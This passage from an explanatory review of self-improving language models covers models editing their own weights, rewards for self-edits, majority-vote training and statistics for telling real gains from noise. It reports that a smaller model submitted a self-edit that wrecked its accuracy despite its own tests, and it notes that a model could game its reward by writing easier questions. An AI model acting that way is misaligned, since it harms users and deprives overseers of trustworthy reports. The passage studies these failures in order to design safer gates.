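In the second protocol, the framework keeps 300 practice problems out of the session's reach. Once the model has settled on an edit, the framework runs a single paired test of it on 256 of these problems, with two answers each and a limit of 4,096 tokens. The model sees the result and then decides. Fan and colleagues report the first eight sessions:

| Session | Edit | Gain in the check | Decision | Accuracy on the 490 unseen problems |
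|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time-step bias raised by 3.0 in 7 layers | +2.5 points | submit | 57.8% |
| 2 | One direction changed in layer 63 | +6.6 points | submit | 61.3% |
| 3, 4 and 7 | None kept after the model's own tests | no check | withdraw | not tested |
| 5 | Decay rate changed in layer 62 | +0.2 points | withdraw | not tested |
| 6 | Decay rate changed in 9 layers | +0.2 points | withdraw | not tested |
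| 8 | Time-step bias raised by 0.5 in 48 layers | +2.5 points | submit | 63.8% |

The unedited model scores 57.2% on the same problems. The edits in sessions 2 and 8 score clearly higher, with p-values below 0.00001, so luck across eight sessions can't explain these gains. Session 1's gain of 0.5 points could easily be chance.

The best edit in session 8 is also the simplest: it raises the time-step bias in the model's linear-attention layers. These make up most of the model's layers, and they keep a running summary of the text so far. According to the model's own explanation, a higher bias makes this summary decay faster, so its reasoning gets stuck less. Session 2 used the same kind of formula as the helper, but with α = 5. This multiplies what the layer writes along u by 1 − 5 = −4, which reverses it and makes it four times as large.

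It is tempting to credit the check with the improvement from 58.3% to 63.8%. But the check comes after the model has finished the edit, so it can stop a bad edit but can't make a good one better. The only decisions it seems to have changed are the two withdrawals in sessions 5 and 6. Several other things differed between the protocols:

- The model could test up to four edits side by side in one forward pass.
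- The prompt asked it to test the parts of an edit separately and keep only those that helped.
- Each session had 3 hours instead of 2.5, although a forward pass could produce at most 128 answers instead of 512.
- The Python session could no longer reach files outside its own folder.

The 63.8% also came from more attempts. It is the best result from eight sessions, and two sessions under an earlier version of the protocol ended without a submission. If Fan and colleagues had stopped after session 1, the second protocol would have looked worse than the first. Nobody has run enough sessions of both kinds to separate these influences.

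The check was also a poor guide to which edit was best. Sessions 1 and 8 both gained 2.5 points on the check, but they gained 0.5 and 6.6 points on the unseen problems. Each check result has a standard error of only 1.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole mismatch. The token limit is a more likely cause, because the check measured which edits help within 4,096 tokens, while the final evaluation allowed 16,384.

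As with Astra's edit, much of the gain comes from the model finishing more of its answers. Session 8's edit cut the share of answers that ran out of tokens from 33.6% to 26.1% and raised accuracy by 6.6 points. The Rio Times notes that the evidence covers only one model family and maths tests. An edit that makes 48 layers decay faster might harm work on long documents, and maths problems would not reveal that harm.

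### Does the model in use only get better?

Over these eight sessions, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 57.8%, 61.3% and finally 63.8%, and Fan and colleagues write that "the model in use only gets better." But this sequence contains only three submissions, and the procedure did nothing to ensure that each would score higher than the last.

Every session starts from the base weights θ₀, and a submitted edit replaces the previous one. Both the check and the final evaluation compare the candidate with the base model and never with the incumbent. The comparison behind each decision is therefore

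ŝ(U(θ₀, e)) > ŝ(θ₀),

and θₜ, the model in use, does not appear in it. If the same three sessions had run in reverse order, accuracy would have gone from 63.8% down to 61.3% and then to 57.8%. Each edit would still have beaten the base model in its check. The sessions differ only in a random seed, so the order has nothing to do with quality, and three different results come out in rising order one time in six.

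A gate that compared each candidate with the incumbent would not solve this if it used the scores from this check. Session 2's edit gained 6.6 points in the check and session 8's gained 2.5, so the gate would have kept session 2's edit and rejected session 8's, which was better. The gate would need a check that measures performance under the conditions in which people use the model.

The gains also don't accumulate across sessions. The final model contains only session 8's edit, which accounts for its whole 6.6-point improvement over the base model. Adding session 2's edit might help further, but both edits target unfinished answers and may fix many of the same ones. Fan and colleagues didn't have an edited model run the next session on itself, and they leave that to future work. Zhang and Li merge each accepted edit before the next round, so their experiment is better evidence about a series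 of direct edits.

### Smaller models that ignored their own tests

Fan and colleagues gave three smaller Qwen3.5 models the same task and tools, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. Each model had one complete session on its own weights.

The model with 2 billion weights made no edits. About 90% of its code failed, and its output described it as "a text model without actual neural network weights".

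The 4-billion-parameter model ran 17 paired tests. In every one, the unedited weights solved 40% to 50% of the problems and the edited weights solved none. The model still kept adding changes until it had altered 240 matrices and vectors, and it withdrew them all only at the end.

The 9-billion-parameter model ran 18 tests, but it chose problems that it already got wrong, so the tests couldn't show whether an edit had lowered its accuracy. The model concluded that its changes had "made things worse or had no effect" and submitted them. Accuracy on unseen problems fell from 47.5% to 0%, and every answer became garbled text that ran to the token limit.

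These failures are a good reason not to let the model that proposes an edit also decide whether to accept it. The 4-billion-parameter model had the right evidence but took far too long to act on it. The 9-billion-parameter model collected the wrong evidence and then disregarded it. A check on problems chosen by the framework would have exposed the damage at once, and a fixed rule could have blocked the edit regardless of the model's decision. In the second protocol, the model still makes the final decision, so one like the 9-billion-parameter model might submit an edit even after it fails the check.

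Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability to rewrite one's own weights emerges with scale. The sessions on the models' own weights support this only weakly. At the token limit shared by all four sizes, the 27-billion-parameter model also withdrew its edit, though it differed from the smaller models by acting sensibly on its own test results. It succeeded only in sessions with a shorter limit, which the smaller models never had.

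### Repairing a damaged copy

A second experiment compares the four model sizes more fairly by giving them all the same limits. Fan and colleagues made a copy of each model and overwrote eight rows of one matrix in the copy with strong noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy to zero. The undamaged model then had to find and repair the fault, given only the information that some values were corrupt. Only the 27-billion-parameter model succeeded.

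It found a matrix whose largest weight was 1,397 times the median, while the ratio was at most about 162 in the other matrices it examined. It then capped extreme weights in that matrix and 19 others. Accuracy on 200 unseen problems rose from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. The repair also improved performance on images, which the session had never used. Accuracy across six image tests rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% before the damage. However, the fault was unusually easy to spot, since noise less than a third as strong had barely affected the model.

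When Fan and colleagues applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55.0%. The model's changes to the 19 healthy matrices had therefore lowered accuracy by 22 points, which the model's own tests had not shown. In the last of those tests, the repaired copy gained 16 correct answers and lost none, but no losses were possible because the damaged copy had answered every question wrong.

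## What can serve as the reward for a self-edit?

The 9-billion-parameter model that submitted a ruinous edit had chosen its own test problems and drawn its own conclusion from them. SEAL instead takes its reward from questions and reference answers that people wrote. Several kinds of verifier fall between these two, differing mainly in how much they depend on the model they judge. Heavier dependence saves human labour but makes the verifier more likely to repeat the model's mistakes.

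Most of the evidence comes from a simpler setting than SEAL. The model writes solutions to problems, a verifier picks out the good ones, and training makes those more likely. Each solution is a self-edit because the model writes it and then trains on it. The verifier checks the text rather than the updated model, so computing a reward doesn't require a separate training run. But the reward doesn't measure whether the text is useful for training. For example, a flawless solution to a problem the model always solves gets the full reward, even though the model learns almost nothing from it.

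### An answer key or a program

If there is an answer key, a program can extract the model's final answer and check it against the key. If the model writes code, the program can run it on test cases. Either check is usually quick, and most of the effort goes into writing the answers or test cases by hand.

Grading with an answer key rewards right answers even when the reasoning is wrong. The model may guess the right option, or make two arithmetic mistakes that cancel out. Training on the second kind of solution makes both mistakes more likely.

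### A check of each reasoning step

Xinyu Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, tested whether removing these lucky guesses helps. The experiment used Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model with four billion weights, and GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems with 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. In each of five rounds, the model wrote eight solutions to every training problem, almost 60,000 per round. A filter chose which solutions to keep, and Zhang trained a LoRA adapter on them. Zhang merged the adapter into the model's weights after each round, so the updated model wrote the next batch.

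The strictest filter kept a solution only if it passed four checks:

1. The final answer matches the answer key.
2. A program recomputes every calculation it can find in the text, and at least 80% of them are correct.
3. A named quantity, such as "total", doesn't change by more than half between distant steps without an explanation in between.
4. The numbers make sense for the problem, so a count of people can't be negative or a fraction.

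Suppose a solution contains the step 9 × 5 = 50 but ends with the correct answer, 45. A filter that checks only the final answer would keep this solution, but the second check can reject it. In the first round, the full filter rejected 34% of the 46,836 solutions that had the correct final answer.

Zhang compared this filter with three others: no filter (one random solution per problem), the answer key alone, and a majority vote among the eight solutions. A fifth version added direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs. Here each pair consisted of a solution that passed every check and one with the right answer but faulty steps. These are the accuracies on the test problems:

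| Round | No filter | Answer key only | Majority vote | All four checks | All four checks and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.5% | 80.5% | 80.5% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 82.1% | 84.8% | 84.0% | 84.2% | 84.5% |
| 2 | 81.2% | 86.2% | 85.8% | 86.7% | 87.1% |
| 3 | 78.1% | 86.6% | 86.1% | 88.2% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 75.4% | 86.3% | 85.7% | 89.5% | 90.1% |
| 5 | 73.2% | 85.8% | 85.1% | 91.0% | 91.2% |

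Checking the steps made no difference in the first round. The advantage appeared when the answer-only version stopped improving, and it reached 5.2 points by the fifth round. With 1,319 test problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about one point, so the choice of problems is unlikely to explain the gap. But Zhang gives no error bars, and a second training run might come out differently. The extra 0.2 points from DPO could easily be noise.

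It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from better reasoning in the training data. The answer-only version trained on about 50% more solutions in the first round, so it may have stalled partly because it trained too much on similar texts. Ruling this out would require a sixth version, trained on a random two thirds of the solutions with right answers.

The filter only partly verifies the reasoning. A solution with one wrong calculation in five still passes, and about 22% of the right-answer solutions passed the second check automatically because they contained no calculation that the program could read. The method also still needs the answer key. But the extra checks take only about ten minutes of CPU time per round, so they are worth adding wherever a program can recompute the steps.

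### A stronger outside model

Many tasks, such as explaining a passage, have no steps a program can recompute. A stronger language model can grade the answers instead, but it has to be run on each one.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a grader helps. One model wrote 128 answers to each problem, and a second model graded them. The paper then compared the accuracy of the answers that passed with the accuracy of all the answers. Larger graders improved accuracy more. But when the grader stayed the same and a larger model wrote the answers, the improvement shrank, because a better model's mistakes are harder to spot.

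An outside grader becomes less useful as the model it grades approaches its level of ability, and a company training the strongest model available has no stronger one to use as a grader. A smaller model can sometimes grade a larger one usefully, but Song and colleagues found that this doesn't always work. In either case, the grader lets through mistakes it can't recognize.

### A majority vote

A loop can do without an outside judge by sampling many answers to a problem and treating the most common one as correct. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, uses this as the reward to train a model on test problems without showing it their answers. The model writes 64 answers to each problem. Every answer that agrees with the most common one earns 1, every other answer earns 0, and the model then trains on 32 of the 64 with GRPO. This requires a lot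 of sampling. For AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition with 30 problems, 80 passes through the problems come to about 154,000 answers.

Whether the vote helps depends on how the model's errors are distributed. Suppose a model gets a certain problem right 40% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over six wrong answers. Of 64 answers, about 26 will be right and about 6 will agree on any particular wrong answer, so the vote will almost certainly pick the right one.

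Now suppose that half of the model's answers contain the same slip, such as forgetting to halve the result, and the remaining 10% are scattered. About 32 answers agree on the wrong result, against 26 for the right one. The right answer wins only about one vote in five. If each round of training raises the odds of the winning answer by half, and the favourite always wins, the two cases develop like this:

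| Round | Scattered errors: share of right answers | Shared error: share of right answers | Shared error: share of the popular wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 32% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 25% | 69% |
| 3 | 69% | 18% | 77% |

Both models start with the same accuracy, but the same reward improves one and ruins the other. The damage also becomes harder to undo, because after one round the right answer would win fewer than one vote in 100 in the second model.

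In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a wrong vote. The sample may happen to contain too few right answers, or the model's most common answer may really be wrong. More samples reduce the first problem but make the second worse. With thousands of answers, the wrong result in the example would win every time. Wang and colleagues note that the second problem generally can't be detected without outside supervision, and their method only limits the harm from sampling noise. Checking answers with an outside tool can help. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a case in which such a check overturns a popular wrong answer.

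The gains can be large. With Zuo and colleagues' method, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, and its average over four tests rose from 31.1% to 54.9%. The model improved even though the majority vote was right on only 37% of the AIME problems at the start. Zuo and colleagues explain that 92% of the individual rewards were still correct. Most of the model's answers were wrong in different ways, so they didn't match the wrong majority answer and correctly received a reward of 0.

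That figure overstates how well the rewards guide training. When the majority answer is wrong, every answer that matches it earns 1, and any right answer earns 0. The only correct rewards on such a problem are the zeros given to other wrong answers, and training still pushes the model toward a mistake. Average accuracy suffers little because the model usually failed on these problems anyway.

Some of the gain probably comes from finishing more answers, as with the direct edits in the previous section. On the easiest problems in MATH-500, training cut a smaller model's average answer from 2,339 tokens to 624. The limit was 3,072, so many of the original answers were probably cut off. An answer without a result can't match the majority, so the reward favours shorter answers.

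In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) trained three models with the majority-vote reward and examined the results problem by problem. The models could solve 44.5% of the problems from the start and still could after training. They newly learned only 0.7% and got worse on 21.6%. The weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, got worse on 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems, but its average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, so gains on other problems must have outweighed these losses. Some of the changes may be measurement noise.

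The losses followed the pattern of the second example. Among the MATH-500 problems that this model ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the right answer won about 58% of votes early in training and almost none in the last third. Lin and colleagues found that the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next can serve as a warning sign without an answer key. This share drops when the votes settle, before accuracy visibly falls. They used it to reduce rewards for unstable problems, give small rewards to common minority answers, and skip many updates once a contested problem had settled. With these changes, the share of problems on which the Llama model got worse fell from 60.2% to 28.0%. But the warning sign doesn't show whether a settled answer is right, so using it reduces the damage without removing the cause.

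### The model's own judgement or confidence

A model can also grade its own answers, and researchers call a system that trains on these grades a self-rewarding language model. Song and colleagues compared several ways to grade. The model can label an answer correct or incorrect, explain its verdict and score the answer from 1 to 10, or choose the better of two answers in a knockout tournament. Labeling takes little compute, while explaining requires the model to write more text for every answer.

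Models tend to grade themselves generously. Every model that Song and colleagues tested gave itself 10 out of 10 more often than any other score. Raising the pass mark helped, so the scores carried some information, but a model that misses a mistake while writing can easily miss it again while grading.

How well a model's own labels work as a reward depends largely on the task. On trivia questions, filtering by these labels improved accuracy by less than one point at every model size. A model that doesn't know a date can't find it by rereading its guess. Checking a sudoku is easier than solving one. On small puzzles, the largest Qwen2 model solved 8.8%, but 25.8% of the answers it approved were right. The smaller models gained essentially nothing, since a model still has to be able to check the answers.

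Confidence takes even less computation to use as a reward, because a model already computes a probability for each token it writes. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) use the logarithm of the whole answer's probability as a reward in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. In their tests, right answers tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones. But this reward favours short answers. If each token has a probability of 90%, a 20-token answer has a probability of 12% and a 100-token answer 0.003%. With one model, choosing the most probable of many answers lowered accuracy on school maths because it favoured answers with too little reasoning. Dividing the logarithm by the number of tokens removes this bias, and it generally produced larger gains.

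### Test questions that the model writes itself

Zweiger and colleagues suggest, as future work, that SEAL could let the model write questions for passages that come without them, while it can still see the text. People would not have to write the questions, but each reward would still require fine-tuning a candidate. They report no results for this idea.

Having the model write questions from a passage has an advantage over self-grading on trivia, because the model can look up each answer as it writes the question. Reading a fact is much easier than remembering it, so the reference answers could be reliable even if the model knew nothing about the subject before.

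But if the model misreads the passage, the same mistake can enter both the self-edit and the question. For example, it may mistake the pump's test pressure for its operating limit, write that into its study material, and then reward the candidate for giving the wrong number in answer to a question about the limit. If the model overlooks a detail in both places, the score won't reflect the omission. And if reinforcement learning rewards the model for questions that candidates answer correctly, the model can increase its reward by writing easier ones. A separate model that the outer loop doesn't train would be a safer source of questions.

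### What self-reward can add

A model can improve by training on its own judgements, even though these contain no information that the model didn't already have. Huang and colleagues explain this as *sharpening*. A model may be able to produce a good answer without doing so reliably. In the first example, the vote finds an answer that the model gives only 40% of the time. Training can make that answer the model's usual response, which saves the computation of sampling and voting later.

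In their notation, π(y | x) is the probability that the original model writes answer y to problem x, and r(y | x) is the reward that the model itself supplies. This may be its confidence, its own grade or a majority vote. A sharpened model gives, at least approximately, the answer

y*(x) = the answer y with the highest r(y | x).

This definition does not include the correct answer, so sharpening improves a model only to the extent that the answers the model scores highly are good.

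The theory also shows when sharpening is expensive. For the case in which r is the model's confidence, Huang and colleagues define the coverage coefficient

C = E[ 1 / π(y*(x) | x) ],

where E is the average over problems. If the model writes its most probable answer once in every 50 attempts on each problem, C is 50, and if it does so once in a million attempts, C is a million. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that can only sample answers and look up their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows in proportion to C. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes avoid this cost, but the proof needs strong assumptions about the model. Exploration also only finds y* faster. If the model's favourite answer is wrong, the training still leads to a wrong answer.

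Song and colleagues' *generation-verification gap* measures how much a judge has to offer. Let J(f) be the average quality of the answers that model f writes, and let f[g] stand for the same answers after judge g has filtered or reweighted them. The gap is

gap(f, g) = J(f[g]) − J(f).

When a model judges itself, f and g are the same. Suppose 40 of a model's 100 answers are right. It approves 50 of them, and 30 of those are right, so accuracy is 60% among the approved answers and 40% overall, a gap of 20 points. If the model learns to reproduce the approved answers faithfully, training can raise its accuracy by about 20 points. If the model approved right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, and training on the approved answers would not improve accuracy.

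The gap also explains why self-reward stops helping. When Song and colleagues repeated the process on school maths, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for models with 7 to 72 billion weights. Training removes the mistakes the judge can detect and leaves those it accepts. The models' answers also became less varied. After training, the models solved more problems when given a few attempts at each but fewer when given many, probably because training had suppressed rare correct answers that they couldn't identify as correct.

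### Can longer training find new solutions?

*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a dispute among researchers over whether reinforcement learning only sharpens what a model can already do. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on verified answers do worse than the original models when both get many attempts at each problem. But Liu and colleagues argued the same year that prolonged training can go beyond the original model's abilities.

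Long training can bring out very rare solutions if the reward comes from outside the model, but a majority vote among the model's own answers will normally suppress them. Suppose a model finds the right solution to a problem once in 10,000 attempts. With 64 attempts per round, it has about a 47% chance of finding it at least once in 100 rounds. An answer key rewards only that solution, which makes it more common in the next round. A majority vote gives it no reward if any wrong answer occurs twice in the same round. Whether such a solution counts as new depends partly on the definition, since the original model could already produce it, though very rarely.

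A majority-vote reward doesn't limit the model to the accuracy of its first votes either. In one experiment by Zuo and colleagues, the trained model's average accuracy was more than 20 points higher than the original model's majority-vote accuracy. Each round uses votes from the updated model, so what it learns on some problems can improve its votes on others. The gain doesn't show that the model can solve problems that were previously out of reach, because more complete answers would have a similar effect.

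The 2026 results mostly support sharpening. One is the 0.7% of newly learned problems in the study by Lin and colleagues. Another comes from Xu and colleagues, who tested 22 competition problems that the original model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Three forms of self-training barely helped on these problems, but training on a stronger model's solutions did help. One of the three forms used an answer key, so an outside check wasn't enough by itself. The evidence was inconclusive for the ten problems that the original model had never solved. Their main comparison covered only three rounds with 256 problems each, so it doesn't test the claim about prolonged training.

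## How can a real gain be told from measurement noise?

Average accuracy can hide losses, so researchers such as Lin and colleagues count the changes problem by problem. But these counts are noisy, because an unchanged model tested twice will also appear to gain some problems and lose others. Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens by running an untrained copy of their model through the same tests as the trained ones. Any change in this *frozen control* must be measurement error.

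They trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds with LoRA, with no gate to reject updates. One version trained on the model's own solutions whose final answers matched an answer key, a method called STaR. Another trained on solutions that agreed with a majority vote among eight answers. A third trained on solutions written by gpt-oss-120b, a larger OpenAI model. Learning from another model is called *distillation*. This third version showed whether the tests could detect a real gain, though distillation isn't self-improvement.

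### Why an unchanged model gives two different answers

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the temperature controls how randomly the program picks one. In practice, the same prompt can give different answers even at temperature zero, even though the program then always picks the most probable token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that many evaluations rely on the answer staying the same.

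The reason is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two fours first and then adds 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the order varies because a server processes several requests together in a batch, and the programs that do the arithmetic add numbers in an order that depends on the batch's size. That size depends on how many other people are using the server. Thinking Machines Lab also repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got identical results, which is evidence against the popular explanation that the unpredictable timing of parallel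 processors causes the variation. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because the seed controls only the random choice of tokens, not the arithmetic (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

The rounding differences are tiny, so they matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable. But one different token can change everything after it. In one of the geometry problems Xu and colleagues used, two answers from the frozen model were identical for the first 1,523 characters, but one then gave the correct result of 180 degrees and the other gave 120. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that this effect is especially strong in reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

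Xu and colleagues tested whether batching explains the changes, using 200 problems from MATH-500. When they ran the frozen model twice with 64 requests at a time, 16 answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. When they sent one request at a time, only 4 (2%) did. Batching therefore caused most of the changes. The remaining 4 may have occurred because the hosted service still batched their requests with those of other customers.

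Some server software has begun to use arithmetic that gives the same result for any batch size, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026). This would make a test at temperature zero repeatable, but a single answer still wouldn't be a good measure of ability. Even a useless update changes the weights slightly, which can flip a near-tie just as rounding does.

### Counting losses and gains

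The *corruption-to-learning ratio* compares the problems that a model lost with those it gained:

ratio = (solved before, not solved after) / (not solved before, solved after).

A ratio above 1 means the model lost more problems than it gained. With one temperature-zero answer per problem, the frozen model appeared to lose 9 of the 200 MATH-500 problems and gain 6, a ratio of 1.5. Anyone who mistook this for a trained model's result would wrongly conclude that training had destroyed three abilities for every two it created.

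The excess of losses here is just chance. Nine or more of 15 random changes would be losses about 30% of the time. Noise also distorts the ratio when the counts are larger, because it adds roughly equal numbers of false losses and false gains. Suppose an update really gains 20 problems and loses 2, for a ratio of 0.1. Ten false changes in each direction would raise the ratio to 12/30, or 0.4, making a nearly harmless update look much more damaging.

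Xu and colleagues reduced the noise by sampling 128 answers to each problem and calculating the share that were right, the solve rate. After training, a problem counts as solved if this rate is at least 59% and as unsolved if it is below 41%. In between, it keeps its previous status. These limits come from

½ ± 2 × √(1 / (4 × 128)) = 0.50 ± 0.09,

where the square root is the largest standard error that a rate based on 128 independent answers can have. With this measure, the frozen model lost one of the 200 problems and gained none.

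The solve rates also show that a single answer can mislead. One number theory problem counted as lost under the old measure, although the frozen model solved it about 90% of the time in both evaluations. An algebra problem counted as gained even though its solve rate had fallen from 13% to 2%.

### Did the model reach anything new?

The *expansion statistic* is meant to show whether training lets a model solve problems that were previously out of its reach. It comes from Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*. They count a problem as newly reached if the original model fails in all of k attempts and the trained model succeeds at least once in k attempts. Xu and colleagues set k to 128 and wrote the rate with an adjustable threshold m:

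ERₘ = (problems with 0 successes before and at least m after) / (problems with 0 successes before).

The original rule corresponds to m = 1. In its first evaluation on 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME competitions, the frozen model failed every attempt on 25 of them. In the second, it solved 7 of those 25 at least once, so its expansion rate was 0.280 without any training.

A model can fail 128 times in a row on a problem it is able to solve. If it succeeds once in 200 attempts on average, it has a 53% chance of failing all 128 and a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128. On one of the seven problems, for example, the frozen model usually divided by 32,767 instead of 32,768, but it used the right number in one of 128 attempts. The distilled model solved the problem in 49 of 128 attempts. With m = 1, both results count equally as expansion.

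All seven false expansions rested on a single success, so requiring two seems to solve the problem. Xu and colleagues checked this using evaluations they already had. Each training run had begun with a fresh evaluation of the same untrained model, and the eleven evaluations gave 110 ordered before-and-after pairs. The majority-vote version in this comparison practised on the AIME problems themselves, without their answers.

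| Successes required (m) | First frozen pair | All 110 frozen pairs | Majority vote | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.280 | 0.176 | 0.143 | 0.545 |
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.058 | 0.048 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.000 | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.455 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.364 |

Judging by the first pair alone, false expansions would seem never to happen at a threshold of two, and the majority-vote result of 0.048 would look like a small real gain. But across all the pairs, the frozen model's rate is 0.058, which is higher than the majority-vote result. A threshold of five nearly eliminates the error on this test and still leaves a clear effect of distillation. The right threshold depends on the problems and the number of attempts, though, and a strict one misses small real gains.

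Xu and colleagues therefore dropped the threshold. They pooled the eleven evaluations of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 attempts per problem, and compared these with the trained model's 128 using Fisher's exact test. This test calculates how likely a result at least as good would be if training had made no difference. Suppose the untrained model never solved a problem and the trained model solved it x times. If training had no effect, those x successes could have fallen anywhere among all 1,536 attempts, and the chance that they all fell among the last 128 is

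p = C(128, x) / C(1536, x),

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x attempts from n. For one success this is 8.3%, and for two it is 0.7%. A single success could easily be luck, but two are good evidence of an improvement. With only one earlier evaluation of 128 attempts, it would take seven successes to provide similar evidence.

Testing 60 problems will produce some small p-values by chance. A standard correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the detected improvements to 5%. To check for false alarms, Xu and colleagues took each of the eleven frozen evaluations in turn, treated it as the result of training, and compared it with the other ten. They detected no improvements. Eleven checks are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since the result is compatible with a chance of up to 24% that an evaluation contains at least one.

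### The gains that remained

In the main AIME comparison, all versions were trained on the same problems, none of which were in the test. The table shows the number of improvements among the 22 problems that the untrained model had rarely or never solved.

| Training solutions | Rarely solved problems improved, by run | Change in average accuracy, by run |
|---|---|---|
| Own solutions, majority vote | 2, 1, 0 | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 points |
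| Own solutions, answer key | 2 | +1.8 points |
| Solutions from gpt-oss-120b | 10, 11, 8 | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 points |

Distillation would probably have improved results on more of these problems even if it had simply made the model better at everything. To account for this, Xu and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separates each method's overall gain from any extra gain on rarely solved problems. The extra gain was much larger for distillation, which raised the odds of solving these problems by a further factor of about 6.7 relative to STaR.

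The evidence is weaker for the ten problems that the untrained model had never solved. Distillation improved five of them in at least one of its three runs and majority-vote training improved two, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.35). The test had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from no successes to a 2.4% solve rate, so self-training may have raised the solve rate on some problems to 1% without the test detecting it.

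### The losses that remained

The AIME problems are too hard for measuring losses, because the untrained model reliably solved only 8 of the 60. Xu and colleagues therefore built a third test from 1,163 MATH problems that the model solved about half the time. Many of these were borderline for the model, so changes were easy to detect.

| Version | Average accuracy | Problems gained | Problems lost |
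|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 55.0% to 60.6% | 149 | 106 |
| Majority vote | 55.0% to 59.0% | 145 | 88 |
| Frozen control (median) | no training | 10 | 8 |

Both self-training methods raised average accuracy but lost at least eleven times as many problems as the frozen control. In twenty comparisons of the frozen model with itself, no problem's solve rate changed by more than 23.4 points. Solve rates fell by more than that on 58 of the problems STaR lost and 60 of those the majority-vote version lost.

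In one example, the model had to write 199 in binary and subtract the number of zeros from the number of ones. It was right in 104 of 128 attempts before training, but in only 8 after three rounds of majority-vote training. In the answer Xu and colleagues print, it still converted 199 correctly to 11000111 but counted six ones instead of five. The wrong count had become its most common answer, so a majority vote would now reward it.

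The researchers chose problems whose status could easily change, so these figures don't show how much a model would forget in ordinary use. On the more typical sample of 200 MATH-500 problems, STaR and the frozen control each lost one, and majority-vote training lost two. The losses were real, but they mostly affected problems that the model had solved unreliably.

### Other false conclusions

Xu and colleagues describe four more mistakes that would have changed their findings:

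| Mistake | False conclusion | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed limit on answer length | Distillation destroys the most abilities, with 177 lost problems | The distilled model had learned to write longer answers, and the share that hit the limit had risen from 16.5% to 65.3% |
| Too few problems | The two self-training methods cause equal losses | A pilot with 112 problems gave 24 changes per method, but the comparison needed about 249 |
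| A single training run | Majority-vote training causes fewer losses per gain than STaR | Its ratio was 0.55 in the first run but 1.53 and 1.33 in the next two, while STaR's stayed between 0.45 and 0.74 |
| Ten prompts to test refusals | Self-training makes the model refuse harmful requests 10 points less often | The effect disappeared with 50 prompts |

The larger refusal test was still imprecise. Xu and colleagues ran it three times on the same weights from majority-vote training, and the refusal rate appeared to fall by 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points. They conclude only that any real change was probably smaller than about 11 points, so a loss large enough to matter in practice is still possible.

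In any loop that changes how a model writes, it is easy to mistake wordiness for a lost ability. Among answers that finished within the token limit, the distilled model's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5%. That comparison may be too favourable, because easier problems are more likely to fit within the limit, but it shows why a gate should record how many answers run out of tokens.

These checks are needed even when results during training look good. Xu and colleagues also used the majority vote as a reward for reinforcement learning, and on AIME all three runs ended with the model repeating itself until it reached the token limit. In one run, the votes used for the second update were 85.1% accurate, up from 77.9% for the first, but after the second update the share of test answers that hit the limit rose from 47% to 96%. The same method worked on the easier problems, so the collapse may have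 depended on the settings.

All of these results come from training one model on mathematics problems for three rounds. The model could already solve most of the practice problems, so it had little opportunity to learn anything new. A system that writes harder problems for itself might show a different balance of gains and losses.

### What a gate should compare

A gate that accepts any increase in average accuracy would have kept STaR's second update, which raised accuracy on the 1,163 problems from 59.0% to 59.1%. The update also raised the number of problems that only the trained model solved from 83 to 123, and the number that only the untrained model solved from 48 to 98. This exchange might be acceptable if all the problems mattered equally, but not if users depended on some of the lost ones.

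A gate can also count losses, but it needs a frozen control to interpret the count. To provide one, it can test the unchanged incumbent more than once and count how many problems the model appears to lose. The control should go through as many evaluations as the candidate's history includes, because extra evaluations create more chances for false changes. On the 1,163 problems, Xu and colleagues found that the frozen model lost 5 between two evaluations, but a median of 8 over a sequence of four.

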